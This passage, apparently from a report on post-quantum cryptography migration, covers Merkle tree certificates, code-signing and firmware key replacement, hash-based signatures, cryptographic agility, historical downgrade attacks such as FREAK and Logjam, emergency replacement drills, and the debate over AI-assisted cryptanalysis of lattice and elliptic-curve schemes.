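Chrome will check only the authorities' keys, not the website's own. Garrett explains the difference: a stolen or forged authority key can vouch for any site, while a website's key can only impersonate that site. An owner who wants to check both can list the certificates that a server sends with this command:

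`openssl s_client -connect portal.example:443 -showcerts`

Recent versions of OpenSSL print the type and size of each key on a line that begins with `a:PKEY`. "id-ecPublicKey, 256 (bit)" normally means P-256. The root certificate usually isn't in the list, so the owner has to look up its key or ask the certificate authority.

These replacements still use older algorithms. For post-quantum certificates, browser makers have largely settled on Merkle tree certificates, which avoid most of the extra data. The certificate authority hashes each certificate in a large batch, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, and signs only that hash.

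A batch of eight certificates takes three rounds of pairing. To prove that certificate 3 is in the batch, the server sends three hashes: that of certificate 4, the combined hash of 1 and 2, and the combined hash of 5 to 8. The browser hashes certificate 3, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the top hash, which it has already received through its regular updates. For a batch of about a million certificates, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. With the website's own ML-DSA-44 key and one handshake signature, the total is 4,372 bytes instead of 14,724. A browser that hasn't received the latest top hash needs a larger certificate that includes the signatures.

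Nobody can yet use these certificates on an ordinary public website, but several organisations are preparing them:

- **Chrome:** Ahead of the planned launch in early 2027, Google is testing compatibility with other companies. It reports that most other major browsers have announced support.
- **Apple:** According to Ivezic (2026), in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*, Apple has committed to the format, with rules that require three cosignatures and set a seven-day validity period.
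- **Let's Encrypt:** Tech Times reports that it chose the format in June 2026.
- **Cloudflare:** It announced its own authority in *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026). It has applied to four of the programmes that decide which authorities browsers and operating systems trust, as Zorz (2026), in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*, reported. GeekRadar gives the end of March 2027 as its target for being ready to issue certificates.

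Website owners can prepare by automating certificate renewal, since weekly replacement by hand is unreliable. Valsorda also advises them to update the software that requests certificates and to be ready to replace their current ones at short notice.

### Code signing

A program that updates itself contains a public key and installs only files with a matching signature. The publisher has to replace that key through the update system that the key protects:

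1. Release a version that can check ML-DSA signatures and contains the new public key. Sign it with the old key, the only one that installed copies trust.
2. Sign every later release with both keys.
3. Release a version that requires the new signature and no longer trusts the old key.
4. Keep the first version available for devices that missed it, because they can't check a release signed only with the new key.

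The first step has to happen before anyone can forge the old signature, because after that a device cannot distinguish a genuine update from an attacker's. Publishers who sign with a 256-bit curve therefore have the most reason to hurry. Latacora advises starting with the devices whose signature checks are hardest to update, working out how to get them to trust the new keys, and then retiring the old keys.

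The publisher also has to block downgrades. A release from the second step has a valid new signature but still trusts the old key. If a device accepts that release as a downgrade, an attacker can reinstall it and then offer a forged update. The device should refuse anything older than the release that dropped the old key. Customers who still need old installers can check them against a list of hashes that the publisher signs with the new key.

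### Signatures that don't rest on lattices

The lattice papers are no reason to avoid ML-DSA, but someone choosing a key that must last for decades may prefer a signature scheme whose security depends only on a hash function. NIST has approved three such schemes: SLH-DSA, LMS and XMSS.

Hash-based signatures build on a method for signing one message. To sign a bit, the signer picks two random secrets, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the hash of each. To sign a 1, the signer reveals the secret for 1, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published hash. To sign a document, the signer hashes it to 256 bits and reveals one secret for each bit, using 256 pairs of secrets. A forger would have to find an input that produces a given hash, which no known quantum algorithm makes practical.

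The signer can safely use these secrets only once. A second document's hash differs from the first's in about 128 of the 256 places, so signing it reveals both secrets in those places. A forger can use either bit there and has to match only the other 128. A third signature leaves about 64 places to match, a fourth 32 and a fifth 16. The forger then needs to try only about 65,000 variations of a fake document to find one that fits. LMS and XMSS use a more compact version of this method in which even a single reuse can make forgery feasible.

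To sign many documents, LMS and XMSS join a large number of one-time keys in a Merkle tree and use the top hash as the public key. Each signature includes the path from its one-time key to the top. The signer must record which keys it has used, so cryptographers call these schemes stateful.

Restoring an ordinary backup can then compromise security by making a server reuse a one-time key. Suppose a company backs up its signing server on Monday, when the next unused key is number 120, and signs three releases on Tuesday with keys 120, 121 and 122. If the server fails on Wednesday and the company restores Monday's backup, the next release will use key 120 again. Reuse can also happen when two signing servers hold copies of the same private key. NIST therefore requires signing to take place inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds the private key and tracks which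 one-time keys have been used.

SLH-DSA doesn't need a record of which keys it has used. It picks from so many keys that it hardly ever picks the same one twice, and the keys at the bottom of its structure can safely sign more than once. Its signatures are larger and slower to produce than those of schemes that keep such a record.

| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Signatures per key | Must track used keys |
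|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA-44, for comparison | 1,312 | 2,420 | No practical limit | No |
| SLH-DSA-128s (small) | 32 | 7,856 | 2⁶⁴ | No |
| SLH-DSA-128f (fast) | 32 | 17,088 | 2⁶⁴ | No |
| LMS, 192-bit hashes, 20 levels | 48 | 1,140 | 1,048,576 | Yes |
| XMSS, 256-bit hashes, 20 levels | 68 | 2,820 | 1,048,576 | Yes |

The small version of SLH-DSA computes about two million hashes for each signature, so signing takes a tenth of a second or more. Five of its signatures and two keys would add 39,344 bytes to a web connection, so it is a poor choice for websites. It suits software releases, where a few more kilobytes and slow signing hardly matter.

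SSH developers have also considered hash-based signatures. In July 2025 a user on the OpenSSH mailing list asked for SLH-DSA because of doubts about lattices, but Miller expected to add the ML-DSA and Ed25519 hybrid instead (*Plans for post-quantum-secure signature algorithms for host and public key authentication?*, 2025). OpenSSH removed its experimental support for XMSS keys in version 10.1. Administrators often have copies of the same key on several laptops and in backups, so a scheme that depends on counting signatures, such as XMSS, would be dangerous for those keys.

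### Firmware and hardware roots of trust

When a device starts, a small program in permanent memory checks the signature on the firmware before running it. The manufacturer fixes that program, and usually the public key or its hash, when it makes the chip. NSA warns that these roots of trust may be "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition" and tells operators to specify quantum-resistant signatures when they buy.

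NSA's *CSI CNSA 2.0 FAQ* allows ML-DSA-87 for all signatures, including those on firmware. It also allows LMS and XMSS, but only for signing software and firmware. Stern (2026), in slides on CNSA 2.0, recommends LMS with 192-bit hashes. SLH-DSA isn't on the CNSA 2.0 list, though buyers who don't have to follow the list can use it.

A hash-based signature has a clear advantage for a root that nobody can change. If somebody finds a practical attack on ML-DSA in 2040, a chip made in 2027 cannot switch algorithms as a web server can. The usual objection to LMS, the need to count signatures, matters less here because the manufacturer signs rarely and can keep the key in one place. An LMS key with 20 levels would last 57 years at 50 firmware images a day. A cautious manufacturer could require both an LMS and an ML-DSA-87 signature. Together they take 5,767 bytes, which is very little compared with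 a firmware image of several megabytes.

Owners have fewer options for equipment they already have. Some chips hold spare keys, so the manufacturer can permanently disable the old key and activate another. Switching keys helps only if the chip's permanent program supports a post-quantum algorithm. Otherwise, the manufacturer may be able to add an ML-DSA check to the software that receives updates. That would block forged updates sent over the network, but the chip would still accept forged firmware from somebody who opened the device and wrote to its memory directly.

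The clinic's infusion pumps check RSA-2048 signatures, so they are probably less urgent than a device that relies on P-256. If the manufacturer can add the second check, the clinic can keep using the pumps while it plans their replacement. If it can't, the clinic has to keep controlling who can install updates and replace the pumps before Q-Day.

### RSA-3072 and P-384 as stopgaps

Valsorda reads NSA's acceptance of RSA-3072 and P-384 for roots as a concession to organisations that cannot move their certificates to ML-DSA within a couple of weeks. He prefers ML-DSA where possible, then RSA-3072 or P-384, and RSA-2048 if nothing else works.

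He adds that RSA and P-384 only "might" be fine for now. Attacks tend to improve, and a quantum computer would break both. He is also planning in case attacks on elliptic curves or RSA improve within weeks or months.

P-384 has smaller signatures and signs faster than RSA-3072, but it belongs to the same family as the suspect curves. If the undisclosed weakness affects elliptic curves in general, P-384 may be weaker too. RSA depends on a different mathematical problem, so RSA-3072 looks like the safer stopgap where a few hundred extra bytes don't matter.

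A stopgap takes nearly as much work as the real migration, because the team has to go through all four stages and then repeat them for ML-DSA. A stopgap makes sense for a P-256 root whose devices cannot yet check ML-DSA. A company with an RSA-2048 root gains less by moving to RSA-3072 first, and could usually use the time to prepare for ML-DSA, unless a rule such as NSA's requires the larger key.

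### Finding a half-finished migration

The public web has only partly migrated. Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested a million web addresses between July 2025 and March 2026 and found that one hybrid key exchange dominated, while authentication lagged behind. Online checkers can hide this gap, since *Is your key exchange post-quantum?* (2026) passes any website that negotiates X25519MLKEM768, whatever signature algorithm its certificates use.

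To confirm that a migration is finished, teams need to test that systems no longer accept the old key, in addition to testing that the new one works, as most already do.

| Place | What makes it look finished | Test |
|---|---|---|
| SSH server | The new key logs in | Try the old key, which the server should refuse |
| Private authority | Every server has an ML-DSA certificate | Present a test certificate from the old root to each type of device |
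| Public website | It passes a key-exchange check | List the key types of the website and its authorities |
| Software updates | New releases have an ML-DSA signature | Offer a test device a file signed only with the old key |
| Firmware | The device starts with newly signed firmware | Try to start a spare device with firmware signed only with the old key |

The team should run these tests on spare equipment first and log each time a device uses the old key. The team can then use the log to list what would break without that key. Once the log has shown no uses for long enough to cover monthly and quarterly jobs, the team can remove the old key and repeat the tests on live systems. It should test again after major updates and after restoring any backup, since either can put an old root back on the trusted list.

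## Building systems whose algorithms can be swapped

An organisation that has moved every connection and signing key to the new standards may have to migrate again. CIRG recommends designing systems so that individual schemes "can be replaced quickly if the need arises". Otto reports that NSA's advisory puts as much weight on replacing algorithms as on their strength, because equipment bought today may rely on the same cryptography for years.

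Specialists call this ability cryptographic agility. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a NIST white paper known as CSWP 39, defines it as being able to replace algorithms "while preserving security and ongoing operations". Keeping the service running is the hard part, since changing an algorithm is much easier if the service can be shut down for a month. *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms* (Housley, 2015), better known as RFC 7696, gives the IETF's advice to people who design internet protocols. Housley also co-wrote the NIST paper, which repeats much of the earlier advice.

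### The parts of an agile system

The first part is keeping the names of algorithms out of application code. Suppose a billing program signs invoices in forty places, and the programmer wrote "sign with P-256" in each. Replacing P-256 then means finding, changing and testing all forty. If the program instead passes each invoice to a shared library for signing, without naming an algorithm, an administrator can change the algorithm once, in the library's settings. The settings can also apply different rules to old and new data. Barker and colleagues give the example of a policy that blocks encryption with Triple DES, an obsolete cipher, but still allows decryption so that people can read their old files.

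Most libraries make algorithms hard to swap because the programmer has to name one when calling them. IBM Research's *It’s time for cryptography to get its own abstraction layer* proposes a layer in which the program names only a type of task, such as an ordinary digital signature, and a central policy picks the algorithm. All the algorithms for one task take the same inputs and return the same kind of output, so the program's code can stay the same when the algorithm changes. IBM has released only a partial implementation. Large companies also have to find duplicate implementations in their code first. Microsoft once found 50 separate implementations of the hash function MD5 in the Windows code, according to a 2020 conference panel that the developer Cendyne recounts.

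Messages and stored files also need a label that identifies the algorithm. Housley calls this a minimal step towards agility. Without a label, a program that reads an archive of signatures after a switch has to guess which algorithm made each one.

Systems should renew keys and certificates automatically. Each key belongs to one algorithm, so a new algorithm requires new keys. A server that renews its certificate every week needs only one changed setting to have the new key within seven days. Short certificate lifetimes also take forgotten keys out of use, because a certificate stops working when it expires.

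Systems need room for the larger post-quantum keys and signatures. A database field of 512 bytes can hold an RSA-3072 signature, which takes 384, but not an ML-DSA-44 signature, which takes 2,420. Operators of DNS, the internet's address directory, try to keep each answer below about 1,232 bytes so that it fits into one packet, but a single ML-DSA-44 signature is almost twice that size. Cloudflare's *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC, all 2,420 bytes of it* describes how the company's public DNS service handles such signatures. In its advice on agility, NSA also asks for spare processing power and memory, gHale reports.

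Finally, Barker and colleagues want organisations to name an official responsible for the whole effort. In an emergency, somebody must also be allowed to switch off an algorithm, knowing that some customers will lose their connection. An engineer on night duty will rarely take that decision alone, so the organisation should write down who can take it and who stands in when that person is away.

Some old systems have none of these parts. Barker and colleagues suggest a gateway, a separate box that encrypts a system's traffic for it. The clinic could put one next to its X-ray machine, which supports only RSA-2048, and another next to the image archive. It could then update the boxes without changing the machine. Traffic between the boxes and the old equipment would still use the old encryption, and the clinic would have two more devices to maintain.

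### Negotiation in TLS and fixed versions in WireGuard

One of the two main ways to let a protocol adopt new algorithms is negotiation. In TLS, the browser sends a list of the algorithms it supports and the server picks one. Old and new software can therefore connect during a migration, which is how X25519MLKEM768 could spread without breaking anyone's browser.

WireGuard, a VPN protocol that Jason Donenfeld introduced in 2016, uses one fixed set of algorithms, with Curve25519 for the key exchange. Computers using WireGuard don't negotiate which algorithms to use, so an attacker can't push them towards a weaker choice. The original Linux version had only about 4,000 lines of code, few enough for one person to review. But if one of the algorithms fails, a new version of the protocol must be designed and installed at both ends of every tunnel.

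An administrator who no longer wants to rely on X25519 alone, because of the suspected weakness in the 256-bit curves, can change a setting in TLS. WireGuard has no such setting, but it does let users mix an extra shared secret into the keys. Rosenpass uses this feature to add a secret from a post-quantum exchange.

Housley says the fixed design makes the protocol simpler and leaves administrators no algorithm settings to get wrong. But he insists that even the simplest protocol needs a version number, and he cites WEP, the only encryption in the first Wi-Fi standard, as a warning. Its designers had tied many details of the protocol to one cipher. Researchers published a practical attack in 2001, but the industry didn't release a stopgap until 2003 or finish a proper replacement until 2004. Many shops and offices kept using WEP for years after that because their equipment supported nothing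 else.

A fixed set of algorithms works well where one organisation can update both ends within days, as with a company's own VPN. It would not work for the web, where a server has to connect to millions of devices that other people maintain. TLS combines the two approaches. Computers negotiate algorithms within a version, and the designers release a new version when the negotiation itself needs repair, as it did after 2015.

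### Downgrade attacks

A downgrade attack makes two computers use a weak algorithm even though both support a strong one. Two such attacks in 2015 exploited obsolete encryption options. In the 1990s, US export rules limited the encryption in software sold abroad, so TLS's predecessor included deliberately weak "export" options with 512-bit keys. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but many servers kept the options for another 15 years.

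The first attack, FREAK, became public in March 2015:

1. A browser asks for ordinary RSA, and an attacker in the middle changes the request to export RSA.
2. The server still supports export RSA, so it returns a 512-bit key and signs it with its long-term key.
3. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the short key although it never asked for one.
4. The attacker factors the short key, which by then took a few hours on rented computers, and can read and change the connection.

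Many servers reused one short key until they restarted, so the attacker could factor it in advance. More than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still supported export RSA.

Logjam followed in May and did the same to Diffie–Hellman key exchange, but it needed no bug in the browser. The server signed the numbers for the exchange but not the option it had chosen, so the browser couldn't tell that the numbers belonged to an export exchange. Many servers also used the same prime, so an attacker could do most of the computation for that prime once and then break each connection in about a minute.

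TLS checked for tampering at the end of the handshake, when each side sent a code computed from all the earlier messages. But the key for that code came from the exchange that the attacker had just weakened, so anyone who broke the exchange could also forge the code. Six months after Logjam, Housley warned designers about this circularity and advised them to consider which algorithm protects the negotiation itself.

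TLS 1.3 appeared in 2018 with three defences:

- **Fewer options:** The designers removed the export options and the old RSA key exchange. They also stopped servers from choosing their own Diffie–Hellman numbers, and cut more than 300 registered combinations of algorithms to five.
- **A signature over the negotiation:** The server signs the browser's original list along with the rest of the handshake, so an attacker can't change it unnoticed.
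- **A warning marker:** A server that supports TLS 1.3 but ends up using an older version writes a fixed pattern into the random value it sends. A browser that also supports TLS 1.3 recognises the pattern and ends the connection. In most TLS 1.2 connections the server signs the random value, so an attacker can't erase the marker.

The last two defences would fail wherever browsers still accept P-256 signatures and an attacker can forge them. This is one reason Cloudflare, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), says organisations must disable the old algorithms as well as add post-quantum ones. They then have to change any passwords and other secrets that the old algorithms may have exposed.

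### How long past replacements took

| Replacement | Start | Later progress |
|---|---|---|
| Triple DES to AES | NIST published AES in 2001 | NIST finally disallowed Triple DES in 2024 |
| SHA-1 to newer hash functions | Researchers found SHA-1 weaker than intended in 2005 | Chrome rejected SHA-1 certificates from January 2017, and NIST wants all use to end by 2030 |
| X25519 to hybrids on the web | Cloudflare began preparing in 2019 and switched on a hybrid for all its websites in 2022 | 29% of human traffic to Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption at the start of 2025, 52% that December and 73% by December 2026 |

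The replacement of SHA-1 is a well-documented warning about slow migration. In 2006 NIST told federal agencies to stop relying on new SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010. Browsers took six years longer, and Chrome only stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates in January 2017. A month later, researchers from Google and a Dutch institute published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, which is the first step towards forging a certificate.

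The mathematics caused little of this delay. According to Housley, the new specifications and code were ready fairly promptly. But many software makers put the new function into their next major release instead of an update, and customers took years to install that release and adjust their settings. New firmware for many consumer devices was hard to find or didn't exist. Companies that ran infrastructure waited until every client could use the new function, which gave the owners of old clients no reason to hurry.

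Hybrid key exchange spread faster because a few companies control most browsers and phones and can update them automatically. The share of protected traffic was 29% at the start of 2025 (InfoQ, 2025), more than two years after Cloudflare enabled the hybrid on its side, and it almost doubled within a year. SiliconANGLE (2025) attributes part of the rise to an iPhone software update that enabled the hybrid by default and caused immediate jumps in some regions. A company whose equipment doesn't update automatically should expect a timetable closer to SHA-1's.

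Both guides note that algorithms rarely fail without warning. SHA-1's users had twelve years' notice, though SIKE's users had none. A team can prepare for slow failures with an ordinary migration, but it needs a rehearsed plan for a sudden one.

### A replacement drill

Suppose NIST declares P-256 unsafe for every purpose at 9 a.m. on a Monday because ordinary computers can now recover its private keys. The drill below follows the clinic's patient portal and then a fleet of devices. Both cases and all the hours are invented for planning, and they assume the inventory is complete and the replacements are ready.

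The clinic has moved its main connections to X25519MLKEM768. It still uses P-256 in the portal's certificate, the signed tokens that keep patients logged in, a fallback key exchange for old browsers, and the connection an outside laboratory uses to deliver test results.

| Hours after the news | Owner | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | IT manager | Confirm the news and list every inventory entry that contains P-256 |
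| 1–2 | Clinic director | Decide to switch, and accept that some old browsers will lose access |
| 2–4 | IT manager and web contractor | Turn off P-256 key exchange at the delivery network and the origin server |
| 4–8 | Web contractor | Install a certificate with a new type of key, from an authority that doesn't use P-256, and revoke the old one |
| 8–10 | Web contractor | Sign login tokens with a new key and reject the old one, which logs everybody out |
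| 10–12 | IT manager | Try to connect with P-256 and with an old token, and check that both attempts fail |
| 12–72 | Laboratory's IT contact | Update the laboratory's connection, while staff collect urgent results by phone |

The clinic can finish switching its own systems by nine in the evening, but the laboratory takes until Thursday. The clinic could shorten the wait by putting a maximum switching time into the laboratory's contract. The plan also fails easily at the second step, because the portal will stay on P-256 for another day if the director is on a plane and has no deputy. The third step is quick only because the clinic already has a list of the places to change, as Latacora recommends.

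Over the following days, the clinic should replace passwords and access keys that crossed the internet under P-256 alone. Switching algorithms later can't protect patient records that somebody has already intercepted, so the clinic should use two schemes at once for long-lived data, even if it can replace either in a day.

The second case is a company with 20,000 supermarket refrigeration controllers that report temperatures over the mobile network. 17,000 controllers trust both a P-256 key and an ML-DSA key, and will stop trusting the P-256 key when they receive an instruction signed with the ML-DSA key. Another 2,400 need new firmware before they can use ML-DSA. The remaining 600 have a start-up chip that accepts only P-256.

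| Hours after the news | Owner | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Security lead | Confirm the news and count the controllers by model and firmware version |
| 2–3 | Head of operations | Decide to switch, and stop all ordinary releases |
| 3–8 | Network engineer | Have the mobile operator limit the controllers to the company's own servers |
| 8–24 | Firmware lead | Test the instruction to drop P-256 on every hardware model |
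| 24–48 | Release engineer | Send it to 200 controllers and watch for lost contact |
| 48–72 | Release engineer | Send it to another 2,000 |
| 72–168 | Release engineer | Send it to the remaining 14,800 |
| 168–840 | Firmware lead | Build, test and install new firmware on the 2,400 older controllers |
| 168–1,176 | Field service manager | Replace the last 600 at 20 a day, if spares are in stock |

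The mobile operator's restriction gives the company time for the remaining work. After hour eight, somebody who can forge an update can no longer deliver it over the internet, though they could still plug a laptop into a controller in a shop.

Controllers that lose contact after the switch are a harder problem. The company could let each one return to P-256 if it can't reach the server within an hour, which would save many visits by technicians. But this would allow a downgrade attack, because an attacker could force a controller back to P-256 by blocking its signal for an hour. A reasonable compromise is to allow the return only until the controller first connects with the new key, and to have it delete the old key at that point.

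The company can't copy this timetable for every product. Housley points out that devices that affect health or safety often need certification before anyone may install new firmware. The maker of the clinic's infusion pumps might therefore need months for the step that takes the refrigeration company four weeks.

### Measuring readiness

Two numbers summarise each drill, the time to switch and the share of systems that can switch without new hardware. An organisation should give the time for its slowest system as well as its typical one. The refrigeration company can switch 85% of its controllers in a week, 97% in five weeks and all of them in seven. It can switch 19,400 of its 20,000 controllers, or 97%, without new hardware. Skelly, quoted by gHale, wants organisations to be able to swap a weakened scheme in "weeks, not years". The company would meet that standard, but a single forged update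 on one of the last 600 controllers could still spoil a supermarket's food.

Barker and colleagues suggest tracking the time, cost and ease of migration, and describe four levels of maturity. At the lowest level, each team chooses its own cryptography and nobody has an overview. Regular testing begins only at the third level. A switching time estimated in a planning meeting is a guess, so the organisation should replace it with a measured one as soon as it can.

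Organizations can rehearse a swap before an emergency requires one. The clinic can replace its certificate and token key on an ordinary day and record how long each step takes. The refrigeration company can move 200 controllers to its backup algorithm every six months. Hurst likewise advises organizations to build migration mechanisms "and exercise them in production". Rehearsals can also reveal, before an emergency, dependencies that are missing from every inventory, such as a phone app whose programmer built the old certificate's key into the code.

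### The case against agility

Cryptographic agility has a poor record. IBM Research, which promotes it, admits that putting it into practice "has remained elusive", and Housley wrote in 2015 that earlier attempts had not completely succeeded. Hurst's blog, Unmitigated Risk, describes early work at Microsoft to let governments plug in their own national algorithms. Few used the feature, and some of those who did passed their own algorithm off as one that the protocol already supported.

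Flexibility can also do harm. Every extra algorithm needs code, and programmers are less likely to notice bugs in code that rarely runs. The FREAK attack exploited such a bug together with an unused option. Switching algorithms in an emergency can also make things worse. When researchers published the BEAST attack on TLS in 2011, many websites switched from modern ciphers to an older one, RC4, which was so weak that the IETF banned it in 2015.

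These failures are good arguments against supporting many algorithms, but weaker arguments against being able to change algorithms, because WEP users had no choice and were stuck with a broken one. Housley recommends supporting two sets of algorithms, a main one and a backup, based on different enough mathematics that one discovery is unlikely to break both. Everybody should use both regularly, so that bugs in the backup are found before an emergency. Developers should measure which algorithms people use and delete the rest.

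Most of the other parts of agility, such as spare memory, an up-to-date inventory and a named decision-maker, add no negotiation and so give an attacker no new options. Automatic renewal adds software, but most websites already need it for their certificates. The central policy that IBM proposes carries more risk, because one wrong entry could weaken or disconnect every application at once. An organisation that adopts it should restrict who can edit the policy and try each change on a few systems first, as the refrigeration company did with its first 200 controllers.

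## Whether trying to break encryption makes it stronger

The clinic's replacement drill begins when NIST announces that P-256 is unsafe. A criminal or a spy who found the flaw first would keep it secret, so the warning has to come from people who attack encryption to report what they find. Goldwasser argues in the Fortune commentary of 4 December that this work makes cryptography stronger and that AI should be part of it.

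### Goldwasser's argument

Goldwasser writes that confidence must rest "not on the absence of attacks" but on a system's ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny and to change in response to discoveries. A cipher that nobody has studied has no known attacks. AES deserves more trust than such a cipher because specialists have attacked it for more than 25 years. In July 2026 Anthropic's model modestly improved a 2013 attack on a version of AES that scrambles data in seven rounds. The full cipher uses 10, 12 or 14, depending on the key size. Matthew Green, in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026), considers even this attack nowhere near practical.

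Goldwasser describes AI as a powerful new tool for challenging old assumptions and designing stronger schemes. She welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, national security agencies and cryptographers, particularly when defenders need time to assess a discovery and respond. She accepts caution about disclosure but opposes slowing legitimate research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories.

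Goldwasser is a professor of mathematics at MIT and received the 2012 Turing Award for helping to lay the theoretical foundations of cryptography. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) reports that the commentary also covers homomorphic encryption, in which she has a commercial interest as a co-founder of Duality Technologies. Homomorphic encryption commonly uses structured lattices of degree 8,192 or more, compared with 256 in ML-KEM, and the advantage of Anthropic's attack grows with the degree. CIRG's reassuring estimate covers only ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so Goldwasser's similar conclusion about deployed systems is easier to accept for those two standards than for homomorphic encryption.

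In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI use the same argument to defend testing their models on cryptography. They want to know what a model can do before they release it, and they say that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They write that systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", and they cite Goldwasser's point that slowing research will not stop adversaries.

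Anthropic, OpenAI and Google paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post based on two unnamed sources. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October.

### What past attacks show

NIST invited anyone to try to break the candidates in its post-quantum competition. Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was one of the last three signature finalists when Ward Beullens published an attack on it in February 2022. A laptop needed about 53 hours on average to recover a private key for the smallest version from an earlier round. Rainbow's designers had added layers to an older scheme called Oil and Vinegar to make it more efficient. Beullens's attack exploited those layers and did not break the older scheme. No bank or hospital had to replace anything, because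 Rainbow was still only a candidate. Beullens had also published a weaker attack in 2020, which gave reviewers some warning.

SIKE was broken with less warning. David Jao and Luca De Feo published the key exchange behind it in 2011, and for 11 years nobody found a serious attack on its recommended settings. The attack by Castryck and Decru in July 2022 used extra points that the two sides had to send each other, which had already made some researchers suspicious. It relied on a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Few people knew both the theorem and the scheme, so 11 years without a serious attack was weaker evidence of security than it seemed.

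AI models may be good at finding this kind of overlooked connection. Green writes that the July attack on HAWK needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model applied well-known tools more thoroughly than people had, and roughly halved the scheme's security level in bits. HAWK's designers could repair it by doubling the key sizes, but it would then lose much of the efficiency that made it attractive. Green also thinks that too few people have studied the problems behind public-key encryption, even old ones such as RSA, for anyone to rule out further attacks. He thinks the middle of a migration is an ideal time to look for them, unless AI undermines every problem designers could use instead.

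Scrutiny can also show that a reported attack on a sound scheme is wrong. Two readers quickly found an error in the last of the nine published steps of Yilei Chen's 2024 quantum lattice algorithm, four months before NIST published ML-KEM. If Chen had shown the algorithm only to officials bound by secrecy, fewer people could have found the mistake, and NIST might have held back a sound standard.

Daniel Simon's *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) was refuted in open review nearly as quickly. The draft is dated 31 July, and the refutation appeared by 15 August, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems*.

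The undisclosed findings are a harder test of Goldwasser's argument, because they affect algorithms in daily use and outsiders cannot examine them. If they do concern the 256-bit elliptic curves, public study missed something even though elliptic-curve cryptography dates from 1985. The lattice standards have had much less time, which is why Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by NSA's urgency. The history of SIKE suggests that age is only a rough guide to a scheme's security, and that it also matters how many people have attacked the scheme and which methods they know.

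### Two readings of the lattice result

Valsorda and Anthropic drew opposite lessons from the same lattice attack. Valsorda wrote that, if anything, the attack should give people confidence that the labs are looking at ML-KEM and ML-DSA, "and this is the best they found". Anthropic said the findings left it somewhat less confident in the mathematics of both standards over the long run.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how both can be right. Imagine 1,000 possible worlds that all fit what cryptographers knew before the search. In 800, no practical attack on structured lattices exists. In 100, one exists but will take decades to find. In the other 100, today's AI could find one. Suppose a lab then searches thoroughly and finds only a theoretical attack, as Anthropic did.

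| Practical attack on structured lattices | Worlds before the search | Chance that the search finds only a theoretical attack | Worlds that still fit | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None exists | 800 | 20% | 160 | 70% |
| Exists, but decades away | 100 | 60% | 60 | 26% |
| Within reach of today's AI | 100 | 10% | 10 | 4% |

The 60% is higher than the 20% because a theoretical attack is more likely to turn up if the structure has a serious flaw. The 10% is low because a thorough search would usually have found a practical attack within reach.

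After the search, the probability of an attack within reach of today's AI falls from 10% to 4%, which supports Valsorda's reading. The probability that a practical attack exists at all rises from 20% to 30%, which supports Anthropic's. Valsorda was advising people on what to deploy now, and Anthropic was describing its confidence over decades. A company configuring a web server can rely mainly on the first probability, since it can change the server later. The second matters more to a company building an algorithm permanently into a chip.

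Valsorda's reassurance depends on how hard the lab looked. Suppose it spent only an afternoon and had a 50% chance of missing a practical attack within reach. The 10% in the last row becomes 50%, so 50 of those worlds still fit instead of 10. If the other figures stay the same, the probability of an attack within reach is 50 in 270, or about 19%. That is higher than the 10% before the search, so the same paper would be a reason to worry about the near future.

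This is why CIRG asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. A list of methods would show whether the searchers explored many ideas or stayed with one. Reports of failed attacks would help people choose a backup algorithm. If Anthropic spent months attacking HQC without success, that would be useful evidence that HQC is secure, but outsiders don't know whether it tried.

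Valsorda's reading also depends on Anthropic having published its strongest lattice attack. The companies' statement that the undisclosed findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards supports that assumption, although outsiders can't verify it. If the reported pause covers lattices, the labs may also have stopped looking for attacks. A year without new attacks would then be no evidence that ML-KEM is secure, because it would be the "absence of attacks" that Goldwasser warns against relying on.

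### Systems that nobody can replace in time

Finding a flaw makes a system safer only if its owner can act on the warning. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, expects the hardest part of the transition to be dependencies in systems that are unmaintained or effectively frozen. Research into attacks may do the owners of these systems more harm than good.

Suppose attackers would find a flaw on their own in 2032. A web service needs four years to replace the algorithm once its owner learns of the flaw, and a factory chip has to stay in use until 2040. The table shows how long each would be exposed, again with invented dates.

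| What researchers do | Web service exposed | Chip exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody looks, and defenders learn of the flaw from the first attacks | 4 years (2032–2036) | 8 years (2032–2040) |
| Researchers find it in 2026, warn the owners and keep the method secret | Never | 8 years (2032–2040) |
| Researchers do the same, but the method leaks in 2027 | 3 years (2027–2030) | 13 years (2027–2040) |

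The web service is better off if somebody looks for an attack, even if the method leaks. The chip's encryption gains nothing from the search and loses five years of protection if the method leaks, though a warning could still lead the owner to isolate the machine and buyers to choose a different chip. A warning also can't protect recorded traffic, because somebody has already intercepted it, and a leak lets the interceptor read it sooner.

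The comparison supports looking for flaws in algorithms that most people can replace, provided that the researchers can guard what they find. Attacking a candidate such as Rainbow is especially worthwhile, because nobody depends on a candidate yet and so a published attack puts nobody at risk.

### Secrecy and rumour

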